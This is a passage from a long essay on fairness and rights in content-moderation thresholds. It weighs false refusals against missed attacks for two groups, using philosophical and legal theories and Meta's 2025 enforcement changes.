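Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, offers a case in which even the base rates are equal. Everyone holds a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and an algorithm predicts heads whenever the chance is above 50%. One room has 12 people whose coins have a 75% chance of heads and 8 whose coins have a 12.5% chance. Another room has 10 people with 60% coins and 10 with 40% coins. If the coins land as often as their labels suggest, half the people in each room get heads. The error rates nevertheless differ:

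| Room | People who get tails but were predicted heads | People who get heads but were predicted tails |
|---|---|---|
| 75% and 12.5% coins | 30% | 10% |
| 60% and 40% coins | 40% | 40% |

The algorithm ignores the rooms and no other algorithm could do better, so Hedden concludes that unequal error rates don't make an algorithm unfair. Hedden tests eleven statistical criteria of fairness against the case and rejects all but calibration within groups.

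Much like group B, the people with 60% and 40% coins suffer more of both errors because their scores lie close to the cut-off. But a coin's label contains everything anyone could know before the toss, while the meaning of a post is often plain to a reader who knows the community. B's error rates may therefore reflect missing information that somebody could add to the filter. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a paper in which Eleonora Viganò and colleagues answer Hedden on related grounds, arguing that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints.

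### What equal rates would cost A and B

Equalising the rates in the example does B little good. With a missed harm counted as 20 false refusals (c = 20), the daily costs are:

| Rule | Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Cost to A | Cost to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared threshold | Middle | Middle | 560 | 750 | 1,310 |
| Equal false refusal rates (4%) | Middle | Lenient | 560 | 1,040 | 1,600 |
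| Equal missed harm rates (30%) | Lenient | Middle | 690 | 750 | 1,440 |
| Both rates equal (15% and 30%) | None fits | Middle | 1,950 | 750 | 2,700 |
| Both rates equal (4% and 50%) | None fits | Lenient | 1,360 | 1,040 | 2,400 |

Equalizing false refusal rates gives B 110 fewer false refusals a day but lets through 20 more attacks on its members, so the total harm to B rises from 750 to 1,040. Equalizing missed harm rates at 30% gives A 270 fewer false refusals a day but lets through 20 more attacks on its members, so the total harm to A rises from 560 to 690. B's results don't change in this second case.

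Equalising both rates is harder, because the filter is more accurate for A than for B, so no threshold gives A both of B's error rates. Hardt and colleagues solve this by randomising some decisions. To give A B's false refusal rate of 15% and missed harm rate of 30%, the operator could apply the middle threshold to 64% of the messages that concern A. For the other 36%, it would ignore the scores and refuse about a third at random. This would raise A's cost to 1,950 without benefiting B.

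An operator seeking the lowest total that satisfies equalized odds would choose the last row of the table, where the total is 2,400 and both groups are worse off than under the shared threshold. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that, at every level of strictness, a system with equalized odds can perform only as well as it does for the group it serves worst.

### Levelling down

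Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down, which means making groups equal by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. Sometimes every group ends up worse off. They argue that this happens because researchers measure fairness only as a gap between groups, and a developer can close that gap by worsening results for one group instead of improving them for the other.

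They give several reasons to reject it. It harms people needlessly where accuracy is valuable in itself, as in cancer screening. It fails to show equal concern for the people affected, weakens solidarity and can add to stigma. It also misses a chance to improve the lives of disadvantaged groups, and it conflicts with many theories of justice, including some that value equality alongside other things. Someone who thinks equality matters can still deny that refusing A's messages at random makes the world better in any way that matters.

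Equalising a single rate doesn't have to work this way. Suppose the operator moves B to the strict threshold, where the filter misses 15% of attacks on B. The operator can then raise A's missed harm rate to 15% as well by using the middle threshold for a random three quarters of the messages that concern A and the lenient one for the rest. B's cost falls to 600 and A's rises to about 593, so the total is about 1,193, less than under the shared threshold. But B's gain comes entirely from its own stricter threshold, and the change for A raises A's cost by about 33 without benefiting anyone.

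Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "levelling up" instead, by setting minimum acceptable rates for every group. If the filter had to catch at least 85% of attacks on each group, B would move to the strict threshold and A would stay at the middle one. That pair of thresholds also has the least total harm. The operator still has to decide which error the minimum applies to, because a 5% cap on each group's false refusals would leave B worse off. If the operator required both, no threshold would work for B, and the operator would have to build a better filter or stop using this one on messages that concern B.

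The best defense of equal error rates is that a gap can be a reason to improve a system even if closing it by force would be a mistake. If the filter separated B's messages as well as it does A's, the harm to B at the middle threshold would fall from 750 to 240, with no added harm to A. Hardt and colleagues defend equalized odds partly as an incentive to make such improvements. A decision-maker that can't serve one group well without serving the others well has a reason to collect better data about all of them. The incentive is weaker if the operator isn't harmed by the errors.

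Hellman likewise regards better overall accuracy as the most promising remedy. Hellman thinks a difference in error ratios gives developers a reason to spend more on checking their data and to ask whether the system perpetuates an earlier injustice. For example, it might penalise people for leaving school early after the state gave them inferior schools.

Hedden agrees that a gap in error rates can be evidence of unfairness, and Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, treats providing such evidence as the main purpose of fairness measures. For Fleisher, the strength of that evidence depends on what people already know about the system and its task. In Hedden's rooms, a gap is no evidence of unfairness, because everyone knows the coins were labelled correctly. For a filter that developers trained mostly on A's dialect, the same gap would be good evidence of a fault.

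But it would not identify the fault. Hardt and colleagues constructed two situations in which scores, outcomes and groups had the same statistical relationship. In one, the best score relied on group membership or a stand-in for it, such as the language spoken at home. In the other, it relied on something that directly predicted the outcome and differed between the groups, such as income for repaying a loan. No test that uses only scores, outcomes and groups can distinguish the two situations. An auditor who finds a gap for B would have to read the messages to learn whether the filter is reacting to B's dialect or to something that makes attacks more likely.

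### When writers and targets belong to different groups

In the COMPAS dispute, both error rates describe the same people, the defendants. In moderation, the false refusal rate for B covers harmless messages written by members of B, while the missed harm rate for B covers attacks on members of B, which people outside B may have written. The calculations above put both kinds of message in one pool with its own threshold, but no such pool exists on a real platform.

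Grouping all messages by writer, as the standard definition would suggest, gives the wrong answer for missed harm. It would show whether the filter is equally lenient towards attackers from A and B, which is of little use to the people they attack. Grouping all messages by target or subject would overlook some that are wrongly blocked. If the filter misreads B's dialect, it will also block B's members when they write about football or the weather, and those messages are connected to B only through their author.

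An auditor can compare false refusals by the writer's group and missed harms by the target's group. The impossibility results don't directly cover that combination, since they assume both error rates are compared across the same groups. But separate thresholds become harder to apply. When a member of group A writes a message about group B, the operator has to decide which group's threshold to use before it knows whether the message is an attack or a friendly question. It also has to infer which groups the writer and target belong to, often from the same dialect and vocabulary that the filter misreads.

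The law may also be an obstacle. Hellman concludes that US constitutional law prohibits an algorithm from using different cut-offs for Black and white people, but allows it to use race to decide which other traits to consider. Constitutional law mainly restricts governments, so a private platform would face other rules.

People also disagree about whether protection for B's targets can make up for errors against B's writers. The legal scholar Aziz Huq proposes judging criminal justice algorithms by whether they do a minority more good than harm, counting its crime victims as well as the people scored. By that test, the strict threshold is better for B than the middle one, even though it doubles B's false refusals. Hellman rejects this offsetting. If an exam wrongly gives many well-prepared men low grades, other men who never took it may benefit from weaker competition for jobs, but that doesn't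 make the exam fairer to the men who took it.

Hellman's objection is strongest when a few members of B write most of the group's posts and others receive most of the abuse. When the same people write the posts and receive the abuse, each of them can weigh the extra refusals against the extra protection. One example is the gay man whose post about his family was blocked while an insult stayed up beneath his photograph.

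## The case for extra weight on disadvantaged groups

Someone can doubt that equal error rates matter and still think that harm to B should count for more than the same amount of harm to A. On this view, an error is worse when it falls on people who are already badly off.

Extra weight can change which threshold is best. With c = 20, moving everyone from the middle threshold to the strict one increases harm to A by 440 a day and reduces harm to B by 150, so total harm rises. If each unit of harm to B counts w times as much as a unit of harm to A, the move is worth making when 150w > 440, so w must be above about 2.9.

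B starts from a much worse position. Per 1,000 harmless messages a group writes, the middle threshold causes 62 units of harm to A and 750 to B. False refusals account for 40 of A's units and 150 of B's. The rest comes from missed attacks, which do more harm per message to B because it receives as many attacks as A but writes only a ninth as many messages. Someone minimising total harm has already counted all of this, so a weight above 1 needs a separate justification.

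The weight matters only where the groups' interests conflict. With separate thresholds, A keeps the middle one and B gets the strict one, whatever the weight. The groups would still compete for engineers' time. If a team could prevent either 90 of A's false refusals a day or 50 of B's, a weight above 1.8 would favour B.

### Parfit's priority view

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in *Equality or Priority?* that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." Utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, also tend to help badly off people first, because the same help usually does them more good. Parfit's priority view, or prioritarianism, favours badly off people even when the help does them less good than it would do others.

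Parfit compared being badly off to living at a high altitude. People there find it hard to breathe, but they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Likewise, B's members have a stronger claim because their own lives are going badly, regardless of how well A's members are doing. A prioritarian therefore sees nothing good in levelling down. In *Relative Priority*, Buchak defends a different version, in which benefits to some people count for more because they are worse off than others. On that version, B would lose its extra weight if A's members became worse off than B's, even if nothing changed for B.

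Parfit did not say how large the weight should be and thought people would have to use their judgement. This leaves his view open to the objection in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) that enough small benefits to well-off people can outweigh a large benefit to someone badly off. This happens to B at any weight below 2.9.

Authors who give a number for the weight offer it as an illustration. Leben (2020), in *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, invented data on 800 prisoners and counted the needless detention of a peaceful Black prisoner as 1.4 times as bad as that of a white one, because it may perpetuate a cycle of deprivation. *Fairness Interventions in Classification* (2024) presents FairDream, a method that retrains a model with heavier penalties for errors on groups that an earlier version served badly, and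 uses a threefold weight as its example. If the operator applied Leben's weight to all of B's costs, B's gain from the strict threshold would count as 210, much less than A's loss of 440. With a threefold weight, it would count as 450, just enough to justify the move.

Leben took 1.4 from the ratio of the two groups' reoffending rates, and FairDream calculates its weights from the earlier model's results, so neither measures how badly off anyone is.

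### Rawls and the worst-off group

John Rawls argued that a society should arrange its economic inequalities to benefit its least advantaged members as much as possible, a rule known as the difference principle. For a filter, this becomes a maximin rule, which selects the threshold at which the worst-off group does best. Per 1,000 harmless messages, B is worse off than A at every threshold, and B's cost is lowest at the strict one (600, against 750 and 1,040), so maximin selects the strict threshold. It would do so even if that threshold raised A's daily cost to 5,000 instead of 1,000, because A would still be better off than B per message.

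The result depends on the unit of comparison. If the operator compared each group's total harm, A would be worse off than B at the strict threshold (1,000 against 600), and an operator following maximin would choose the middle threshold.

*Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) turns the idea into a training method that minimises the error of whichever group has the highest error. In its experiments, overall error was no higher than when the researchers tried to equalise errors across groups, and some groups had markedly lower error. The method harms better-off groups no more than is necessary to help the worst-off group.

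Rawls's difference principle covers basic economic institutions, and the least advantaged are the lowest income class, according to *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement. Rawls did not have filters in mind. He also put freedom of expression among the basic liberties, as the encyclopedia's *Original Position* explains, and those take precedence over the difference principle. A strict follower of Rawls might therefore refuse to treat speech as one more benefit to distribute.

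In *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, Buijsman (2023) replies that companies' decisions help shape society, so a just society would need companies to follow such principles too. Buijsman would have developers focus on the type of error that most affects the worst-off group's welfare and accept lower accuracy only if that group gains overall.

A lending study that Buijsman discusses shows why the overall effect matters. Researchers trained a model on mortgage applications and corrected it for bias against Black applicants. The gap in approval rates fell from 17.4% to 1.46%, and approvals of Black applicants rose by 165%. But the overall false positive rate, which here covers loans that people could not afford, rose by 362%. The study did not report how many of those loans went to Black applicants, but Buijsman thinks the correction plausibly left them worse off as a group. At c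 = 20, the strict threshold passes Buijsman's test for B despite the extra false refusals.

### Structural injustice and errors that compound

In *Five Faces of Oppression* (2014, first published in 1988), the philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that justice concerns more than who gets what, and that ordinary habits, stereotypes and institutional rules can oppress people without anyone intending it. Young divided oppression into exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness, cultural imperialism and violence. Cultural imperialism means that a dominant group's way of life becomes the standard for everyone, as when a filter treats A's dialect as normal and B's as suspicious. Violence includes harassment and intimidation, which B's members are exposed to when the filter misses attacks on them.

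On this account, an error against B adds to harm that its members already face. A false refusal shuts someone out of a conversation, which is worse for a person whom employers, schools and other platforms have also shut out. If B's members respond by posting less, or by avoiding their own dialect, developers will have fewer examples for correcting the filter. A missed attack exposes someone who already receives abuse to more of it, and other members who see it may stay away. *Building Solidarity Amid Hostility* (2024), a study of fat people's online communities, notes that platforms often fail to remove hate speech against marginalised groups while removing a disproportionate amount of those groups' own posts.

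Any extra damage already counts in the total, so it can't also justify a higher weight for B. But Hellman (2021), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, gives a reason that does not depend on the amount of damage, which is that compounding an earlier injustice counts against an action. Better data would not always remove the problem, because accurate data can record the effects of injustice.

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes a healthcare algorithm that used patients' past costs to predict their future needs. The US health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients less access to extra care. Hellman's objection depends on the earlier injustice, but the legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson thinks a severe enough pattern of unequal opportunity is a moral concern whatever its origin. For B, Eidelson's approach would avoid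 a dispute over history, but it would require evidence that the filter's errors are part of a wider pattern.

Lazar and Stone's *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023) applies the structural view to the model itself, before anyone uses it to make decisions. Lazar and Stone hold that a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones. They argue for this standard partly to remedy past injustice and partly to avoid sustaining it. They object to Hedden's coin case because it has no background injustice and nothing at stake. They also think poor performance is a greater wrong when it was avoidable or when the model's owner is powerful.

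Their principle gives B a claim to a better filter, which could reduce both kinds of error for B. The principle doesn't specify how much loss to A would be disproportionate, so it leaves the size of the weight open, as Parfit did.

### Which of B's errors gets the extra weight

An operator that gives B extra weight still has to decide which of B's two errors matters more. Leben gave more weight to detaining peaceful Black prisoners but left the weight on releasing dangerous ones unchanged. A similar choice for B would decide the threshold. If the operator puts extra weight only on missed attacks on B, a weight above about 2 moves everyone to the strict threshold. If it puts extra weight only on false refusals of B's messages, no weight moves everyone to the strict threshold, and a weight above about 4.8 moves everyone to the lenient one, where the filter misses half of the attacks on B.

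Giving the same extra weight to B's missed attacks and false refusals doesn't change the trade-off between them. For B, the strict threshold stops 15 more attacks a day but blocks 150 more harmless messages, so it is an improvement only if one missed attack is worse than ten false refusals. If B's members judged a missed attack to be as bad as eight false refusals, extra weight on B would strengthen the case against the strict threshold.

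*Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (2023) recommends that moderation make AI systems safer for marginalised communities and that filters not disproportionately penalise social groups. Both aims are consistent with giving disadvantaged groups extra weight, but moving the refusal threshold serves one at the expense of the other.

### Who counts as worse off

Parfit considered giving priority to people who are worse off over their whole lives, to people who are worse off now, or to those with the most urgent needs. These can be different people. A rich and successful member of B who receives death threats this week has an urgent need for protection but may have had a better life than most members of A. Buijsman faced the same choice in medicine, between the sickest patients and the poorest, and concluded that the difference principle favours the poorest.

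A group's weight can only be an average over its members. Suppose harm to a badly off person counts four times as much as harm to anyone else, and that half of B's members are badly off but only a tenth of A's. If errors fall evenly within each group, the average weight is 2.5 for B and 1.3 for A. Harm to B counts only about 1.9 times as much as harm to A, which is too little to justify the strict threshold. With these proportions, harm to a badly off person would have to count more than ten times as much as harm to anyone else to justify it.

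A defender can answer that a filter has no information about a writer's life and that collecting it would be intrusive, so group membership may be the best available sign of disadvantage. This reply is stronger when the disadvantage comes from how others treat the group, as when strangers attack even wealthy members of B for belonging to it.

Overlapping identities make it even harder to put groups in a single ranking. Young wrote that the same person can be privileged in some respects and oppressed in others, and that disputes over whose oppression is most fundamental had been fruitless. Simple rules can also handle combined identities badly. In 2017 ProPublica reported that Facebook's rules at the time protected "white men" but not "black children", because race and gender were protected characteristics and age was not. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026)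 found that common ways of ranking or weighting priority groups produce uneven results for people who belong to several.

Some fairness measures also understate the harm to small groups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) criticises an approach by Michael Kearns and colleagues that multiplies a group's gap in error rates by its share of the data. At the middle threshold, B's false refusal rate is about 10 points above the platform's average, and B writes a tenth of the harmless messages, so its score is about 1 point. If 100 of B's messages came from its older women and the filter refused half of them, these women's score would be only about 0.45 points, although they would be much worse off than B as a whole. The paper proposes that disadvantaged groups should get at least the same weight as everyone else, which is a weaker requirement than Parfit's.

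### Paternalism

The strict threshold is meant to protect B, but it refuses 30% of B's harmless messages, twice as many as the middle threshold. Critics can call this paternalism, because an operator restricts people's speech for their own good. Young similarly complained that professionals in welfare agencies decide what the people they serve need and treat those people's dependence as a reason to override their choices.

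The filter often blocks messages from people other than those it protects, which partly answers the charge of paternalism. Blocking one member's post to catch an attack on another isn't paternalistic towards the writer, though the writer can still object to being blocked.

Another reply is that disadvantaged groups may want stricter moderation. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) had people judge the same comments and found that women, racial minorities and lesbian, gay and bisexual people were generally more likely to ask for removal. The predicted probability of asking for removal was 39% for Asian participants, 35% for Black participants and 33% for Hispanic participants. It was 33% for lesbian, gay and bisexual participants, compared with 31% for everyone else. These figures support some extra caution, but even the group that asked for the most removals would leave most comments up. The participants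 also judged other people's comments, so the results are weak evidence of how many of their own posts they would give up for more protection.

Operators could let each user decide what to filter from view. *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (2023) studies tools for this, which are meant partly to let marginalised people take part on their own terms. Such tools answer the objection for readers, but they do less for a writer whose post the platform blocks before anyone sees it.

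### Unequal treatment of individuals

Under a shared strict threshold, the filter refuses 540 more of A's harmless messages a day. The people who wrote them may have done nothing to disadvantage B, and some may be worse off than the people who benefit. Separate thresholds avoid these extra refusals, but two people whose messages have the same risk score can then get different decisions because of their group.

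In 2019 Facebook's researchers asked thousands of users to rank abusive posts. Even white conservatives consistently rated posts aimed at minorities as the most harmful, according to Axios' *Facebook sidelined hate speech study* (2021). Yet the company's software was more aggressive in detecting comments that denigrated white people than in detecting attacks on any other group. Roughly 90% of the hate speech subject to removal was contempt and disgust towards white people and men, according to an internal document from April 2020 that the Press Herald described.

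The researchers proposed retuning the software to focus on attacks against minorities, but Facebook decided against it. Facebook did make some changes in 2020, when engineers gave lower priority to contemptuous comments about "Whites," "men" and "Americans," according to Business Report's *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments*. Such comments still broke the rules, and users could still report them.

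A white user who received one of those comments would have less automatic protection than before. Defenders can reply that identical rules had not protected people equally, because the software dealt mostly with attacks that users of many backgrounds considered less harmful. That defence doesn't need extra weight for disadvantaged people, since someone minimising total harm would also start with the worst attacks. Extra weight is needed only to justify protecting B before A when the attacks on them are equally harmful.

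*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* defends separate cut-offs on different grounds. People do not usually think a hiring process is biased merely because its judgements are not calibrated across groups, and according to the paper, there is no reason to hold algorithms to another standard. It concludes that correcting unequal false positive rates after a model has produced its scores can be fair in principle. For B, however, that correction would mean a more lenient cut-off, while extra weight at c = 20 favours a stricter one.

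## The case for putting rights first: free expression, protection from hate, and proportionality

Minimising total harm, equalising error rates and giving extra weight to the badly off all start by counting errors. People who put rights first start by asking what an operator may do to a person, and they deny that a large enough benefit to others always justifies mistreating someone. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights in this sense as trumps over the general welfare.

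Rights can support opposite thresholds. For B, the strict threshold blocks 150 more harmless messages a day than the middle one and stops 15 more attacks. A defender of free expression objects to the strict threshold because it silences 150 writers who did nothing wrong, while a defender of protection from hate objects to the middle one because it lets 15 more attacks reach people with an equal claim to take part.

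### Wrongful suppression as the graver wrong

Nadine Strossen, a former president of the American Civil Liberties Union, argued in *HATE* (2018) that governments should punish speech only when it directly causes specific, imminent and serious harm, as a threat can, and not for its hateful message alone. She thinks that "hate speech" is too vague for officials to apply evenly, and that they will tend to use it against dissenters and minorities. When the University of Michigan had a speech code in the late 1980s, white students accused Black students of racist speech in more than 20 cases, according to Strossen.

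US constitutional law reflects a similar preference. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) cites John Hart Ely's summary of First Amendment doctrine, that "false-positives are not to be tolerated." Under this doctrine, some harm is missed so that lawful speech is not deterred.

One reason to treat a false refusal as worse than an equally harmful missed attack is that the operator itself blocks the writer, while someone else makes the attack. This reason is weaker if the platform also recommends the attack to more readers. For a chatbot, the same distinction is a reason to treat the missed attack as worse, because the operator's own product writes the requested abuse, while a refusal only withholds help.

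Only a system that refuses nothing can guarantee no false refusals, so a workable version of this view requires near-certainty before refusing. An operator who removes a post only if it is at least 99% likely to be harmful acts as if one false refusal were as bad as 99 missed harms. Defenders can reject that description by pointing to criminal courts, which require proof beyond reasonable doubt out of respect for the accused, not because anyone has calculated how bad a wrongful conviction is. But few people would let 99 death threats through to avoid removing one joke, and Strossen's exception for serious, imminent harm avoids that result.

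The First Amendment restrains governments, and platforms have their own speech rights in choosing what to host. Douek adds that a platform following First Amendment rules would soon fill with spam and adult content.

### Hate that takes away standing or a voice

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012) that a decent society assures all its members that others will treat them as equals at work, at school and in the street. People who publish hatred undermine that assurance by showing their targets that they can't count on equal treatment, and showing other bigots that they aren't alone. Waldron distinguishes this loss of standing from hurt feelings, which he does not think the law should prevent.

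If Waldron is right, the harm from missed attacks is partly cumulative. Hundreds of insults that stay visible for months can badly damage a group's standing, even if one insult does little. The harm from missing one more attack then depends on how much abuse is already visible, so a fixed ratio for weighing missed attacks against wrongful refusals would be too simple.

Dworkin objected that a law's legitimacy depends partly on everyone being free to argue against it. He thought a state that silences opponents of its anti-discrimination laws loses some of its right to enforce those laws against them. The objection is weaker against a platform, which doesn't make the law and whose users can often speak elsewhere.

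The legal scholar Mari Matsuda argued in *Public Response to Racist Speech* (1989) that the burden of society's tolerance for racist speech falls on its targets. Some leave jobs or homes, avoid public places or stop speaking out. Matsuda would restrict only messages of racial inferiority that are persecutory, hateful and degrading, and are directed at a historically oppressed group. This definition partly answers Strossen's worry about Michigan because it excludes most of what minorities say about the majority. It also excludes reclaimed slurs that members of a group use in solidarity. But a filter can apply the definition only if it can determine who is speaking and with what intent, which the text alone often doesn't show.

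Another argument is that hostile speech can silence people who remain free to talk. The philosopher Rae Langton, in *Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts* (1993), started from the idea that people do things by speaking, such as promising or refusing. They can lose that ability if listeners no longer recognise what they are doing. Langton's main example is a woman who says "no" to a man who fails to recognise it as a refusal. Langton thinks pornography can cause this failure.

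A filter can similarly harm the people this argument is meant to protect. If a gay man greets his friends with a reclaimed slur, a filter may misclassify the greeting as an attack and stop it from reaching them.

### Necessary, proportionate and sometimes wrong

Courts in many countries use a proportionality test when rights conflict with other interests. The test usually requires a restriction to have a legitimate aim, help achieve it, limit the right no more than necessary, and do enough good to justify the loss.

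The test rules out some of the choices for A and B. If the aim is to protect B, and separate thresholds are lawful and workable, a shared strict threshold restricts more than necessary, because tightening only B's threshold would protect B just as well. Refusing some of A's messages at random to equalise error rates also fails the test, because it protects nobody.

The necessity step also favours milder measures where they work, such as adding a warning label or showing a post to fewer people. If nothing milder would stop the 15 extra attacks that the strict threshold catches, the operator must again weigh one error against the other and decide whether stopping those attacks justifies blocking 150 harmless messages.

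Douek mainly argues that platforms have to apply the test to whole systems, because nobody can decide every post correctly at their scale. In March 2020 Facebook banned adverts for medical face masks to stop people profiting from the pandemic. Its filters then obstructed volunteers who were sewing masks for medical workers, while some scammers' adverts kept running. Douek thinks the useful questions about such a ban are what error rates are acceptable and which kind of error the platform should prefer.

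A stricter threshold isn't always better, even for images of child sexual abuse, which almost everyone wants removed. Douek describes a tool that Cloudflare offered to the websites it serves, which matches uploads against known abuse images. Too many false matches could overwhelm the people who investigate them, so Cloudflare let each customer set its own threshold.

Critics object that competing interests can't be measured on a common scale. US Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia compared such balancing to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Douek replies that judges who claim only to sort speech into categories are balancing too, but less openly. Platforms are also poor judges of proportionality, because they have a financial stake in the result and no public mandate.

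A platform could also use the inevitability of error as an excuse. In 2020 Facebook failed to remove an event page calling for people to bring weapons to a protest in Kenosha, Wisconsin. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, called this an operational mistake. It later emerged that users had reported the event 455 times, or 66% of all event reports that day. Douek concludes that this was a failure of the system, and that outsiders need to know how the system works to judge which errors are reasonable.

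### When both errors silence the same people

The rights to free expression and to protection from hate are easier to weigh against each other when they belong to different people. In B's case, the filter may remove some of the members' posts while abuse deters the same members from posting others. B's right to speak can therefore be used to argue for either threshold.

Suppose the operator wants only to let B's members say as much as possible, and that each attack that gets through leads them to withhold *d* harmless messages. Moving B from the middle threshold to the strict one blocks 150 more messages, but it also stops 15 more attacks, which would have led members to withhold 15 × *d* messages. B's members therefore say more under the strict threshold if *d* is above 10. They say most under the lenient threshold if *d* is below 5.5, and under the middle one if *d* is between those values.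 These break-even points would be higher if false refusals also discouraged people from posting again.

So even someone who cares only about expression needs to know how much speech is lost to abuse. Douek calls this an important empirical question. Others would say that *d* leaves something out. Strossen's supporters may think it worse for an operator to block a message than for its author to withhold it, while Waldron would count the lost standing of community members who never meant to post.

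Removing abuse may not always free a minority to speak, either. *Spiral of Silence* (Bao and Liu, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which removing toxic posts gives the remaining posts more readers. For political minorities, many of those extra readers belong to the hostile majority. If hostility between the camps is strong enough, members of the minority expect more angry reactions and post less, even though the rules are neutral and the system removes only toxic posts. The model has not been fitted to data from any platform, so it is a reason to measure *d* for each community rather than assume it is large.

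### Meta's decision to require more confidence

On January 7, 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Facebook and Instagram would remove fewer posts. Their automated systems would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations, and Meta would rely more on users' reports for lesser ones. Meta would also require a higher level of confidence before the systems removed anything. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta would miss more harmful content, but said it would also take down fewer innocent people's posts.

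Meta justified the change with an estimate of its own mistakes. In December 2024 it removed millions of items a day, and one or two in every ten of those removals, excluding large spam attacks, may have been wrong, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). In the United States, Meta turned off the automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several reviews before a removal. It reported that mistakes there had halved by the end of March 2025, and in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) it put the reduction at more than 75%.

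But a company that removes less will make fewer wrongful removals even if its judgement is no better, as Social Media Today pointed out. Facebook took action on 5.8 million items of hateful content in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, a fall of 79%, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. If the same share of removals had been wrongful in both quarters, the number of wrongful removals would also have fallen by 79%. When an Australian royal commission asked Benjamin Good, a policy director at Meta, for a plausible explanation of the fall, he said he didn't know, but that relying on reports was less prone to over-enforcement.

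Precision, the share of removals that are correct, is a better guide to whether Meta's judgement has improved. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first global figures, more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. By the end of June 2026, the figures were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). If the estimates cover comparable removals, the share of incorrect removals had fallen from 10–20% to 8–9%. A bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of false positives, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

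Precision is a poor measure of how errors fall on communities. In the example, it would even make B look better served than A. At the middle threshold, attacks make up 32% of the messages the filter refuses for B and 20% of those it refuses for A, yet it refuses B's harmless messages nearly four times as often as A's.

Meta also estimates that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of all content. If it wrongly removed 5% of the posts from a community that writes 1% of all posts, that would add only 0.05 percentage points to the figure.

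Meta tracks missed harm with prevalence, a published estimate of how much of what people view breaks its rules. In the first quarter after the announcement, prevalence changed little in most categories. For bullying and harassment on Facebook, it rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%.

But Meta rewrote its rules on hateful conduct when it raised its thresholds, and prevalence counts only content that the rules forbid. The *Social Media Safety Index* from GLAAD, a US LGBTQ advocacy group, objects that the new rules explicitly allow users to call LGBTQ people mentally ill. Such a post no longer counts as missed harm, however many people see it.

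Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, describes a Center for Countering Digital Hate study of almost 8 million Facebook comments directed at members of Congress. The study found that abuse tripled after Meta changed its standards, though political events may explain part of the rise. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, found that Instagram failed to remove 93% of the hateful and extremist content its researchers reported, according to The Jerusalem Post. Because the researchers chose what to report, this doesn't show what share of all such content Instagram misses. But failing to remove reported content matters more now that Meta relies on reports.

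The campaign group UltraViolet (2025), with GLAAD and All Out, surveyed more than 7,000 users, mainly women and LGBTQ people. Of these, 77% felt less safe expressing themselves on Meta's platforms, and more than a quarter said they had been direct targets of hate or harassment. The groups recruited people through email and social media, as The Advocate reported, so people unhappy with Meta's change may have been more likely to answer. The survey suggests that abuse discourages some users from speaking, but it can't show how many posts they withheld.

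Supporters of free expression were divided too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automation had caused mistakes, some of which had heavily censored LGBTQ content, but later warned that the new hateful conduct rules would harm vulnerable users. In *Will Meta's changes to content moderation work?* (2025), Index on Censorship questioned whether the changes would help expression.

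Some communities complain of both errors, and moving the threshold can't resolve both complaints. Good told the commission that after the October 7, 2023 attacks, Jewish users had described losing posts in which they spoke out against antisemitism. In the opening letter of GLAAD's *Social Media Safety Index 2026* (2026), the group's president accuses Meta and YouTube of removing protections against harassment and failing to stop the wrongful suppression of LGBTQ creators.

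### The Oversight Board on reclaimed terms

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds to review its moderation decisions independently, applies a version of the proportionality test from international human rights law. Its main decision on reclaimed slurs is "Reclaiming Arabic words" (2022). An Instagram account about queer life in Arab culture had posted pictures of words used to insult effeminate men. *Using LLMs to Moderate Content* (Boicel, 2024) lists "zamel", "foufou" and "tante/tanta" among them. The user had suffered such abuse and wanted to take away the words' power.

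Meta's moderators, all fluent in Arabic, reviewed the post five times. They first left it up, then removed it, restored it after an appeal, removed it again, and rejected a second appeal. Meta says it then escalated the post for another internal review, found no violation, and restored it. The Board selected the case after that review had begun.

The Board found that the removal was a clear error. Meta's rules already allowed slurs that people used about themselves or in an empowering way, so the moderators had misapplied that exception. The Board was especially concerned because social media is one of the few places where LGBTQ people can speak freely in countries that punish their expression. It asked Meta to translate its guidance for moderators into Arabic and explain how it compiles its lists of slurs.

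Meta made the same mistake in two other cases. In "Heritage of Pride", it removed an Instagram picture of a man with a sign that reclaimed an anti-gay slur. In "Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance", it removed a post in which a drag performer used a similar word to refer to themselves. Meta reversed both decisions after the Board brought them to its attention.

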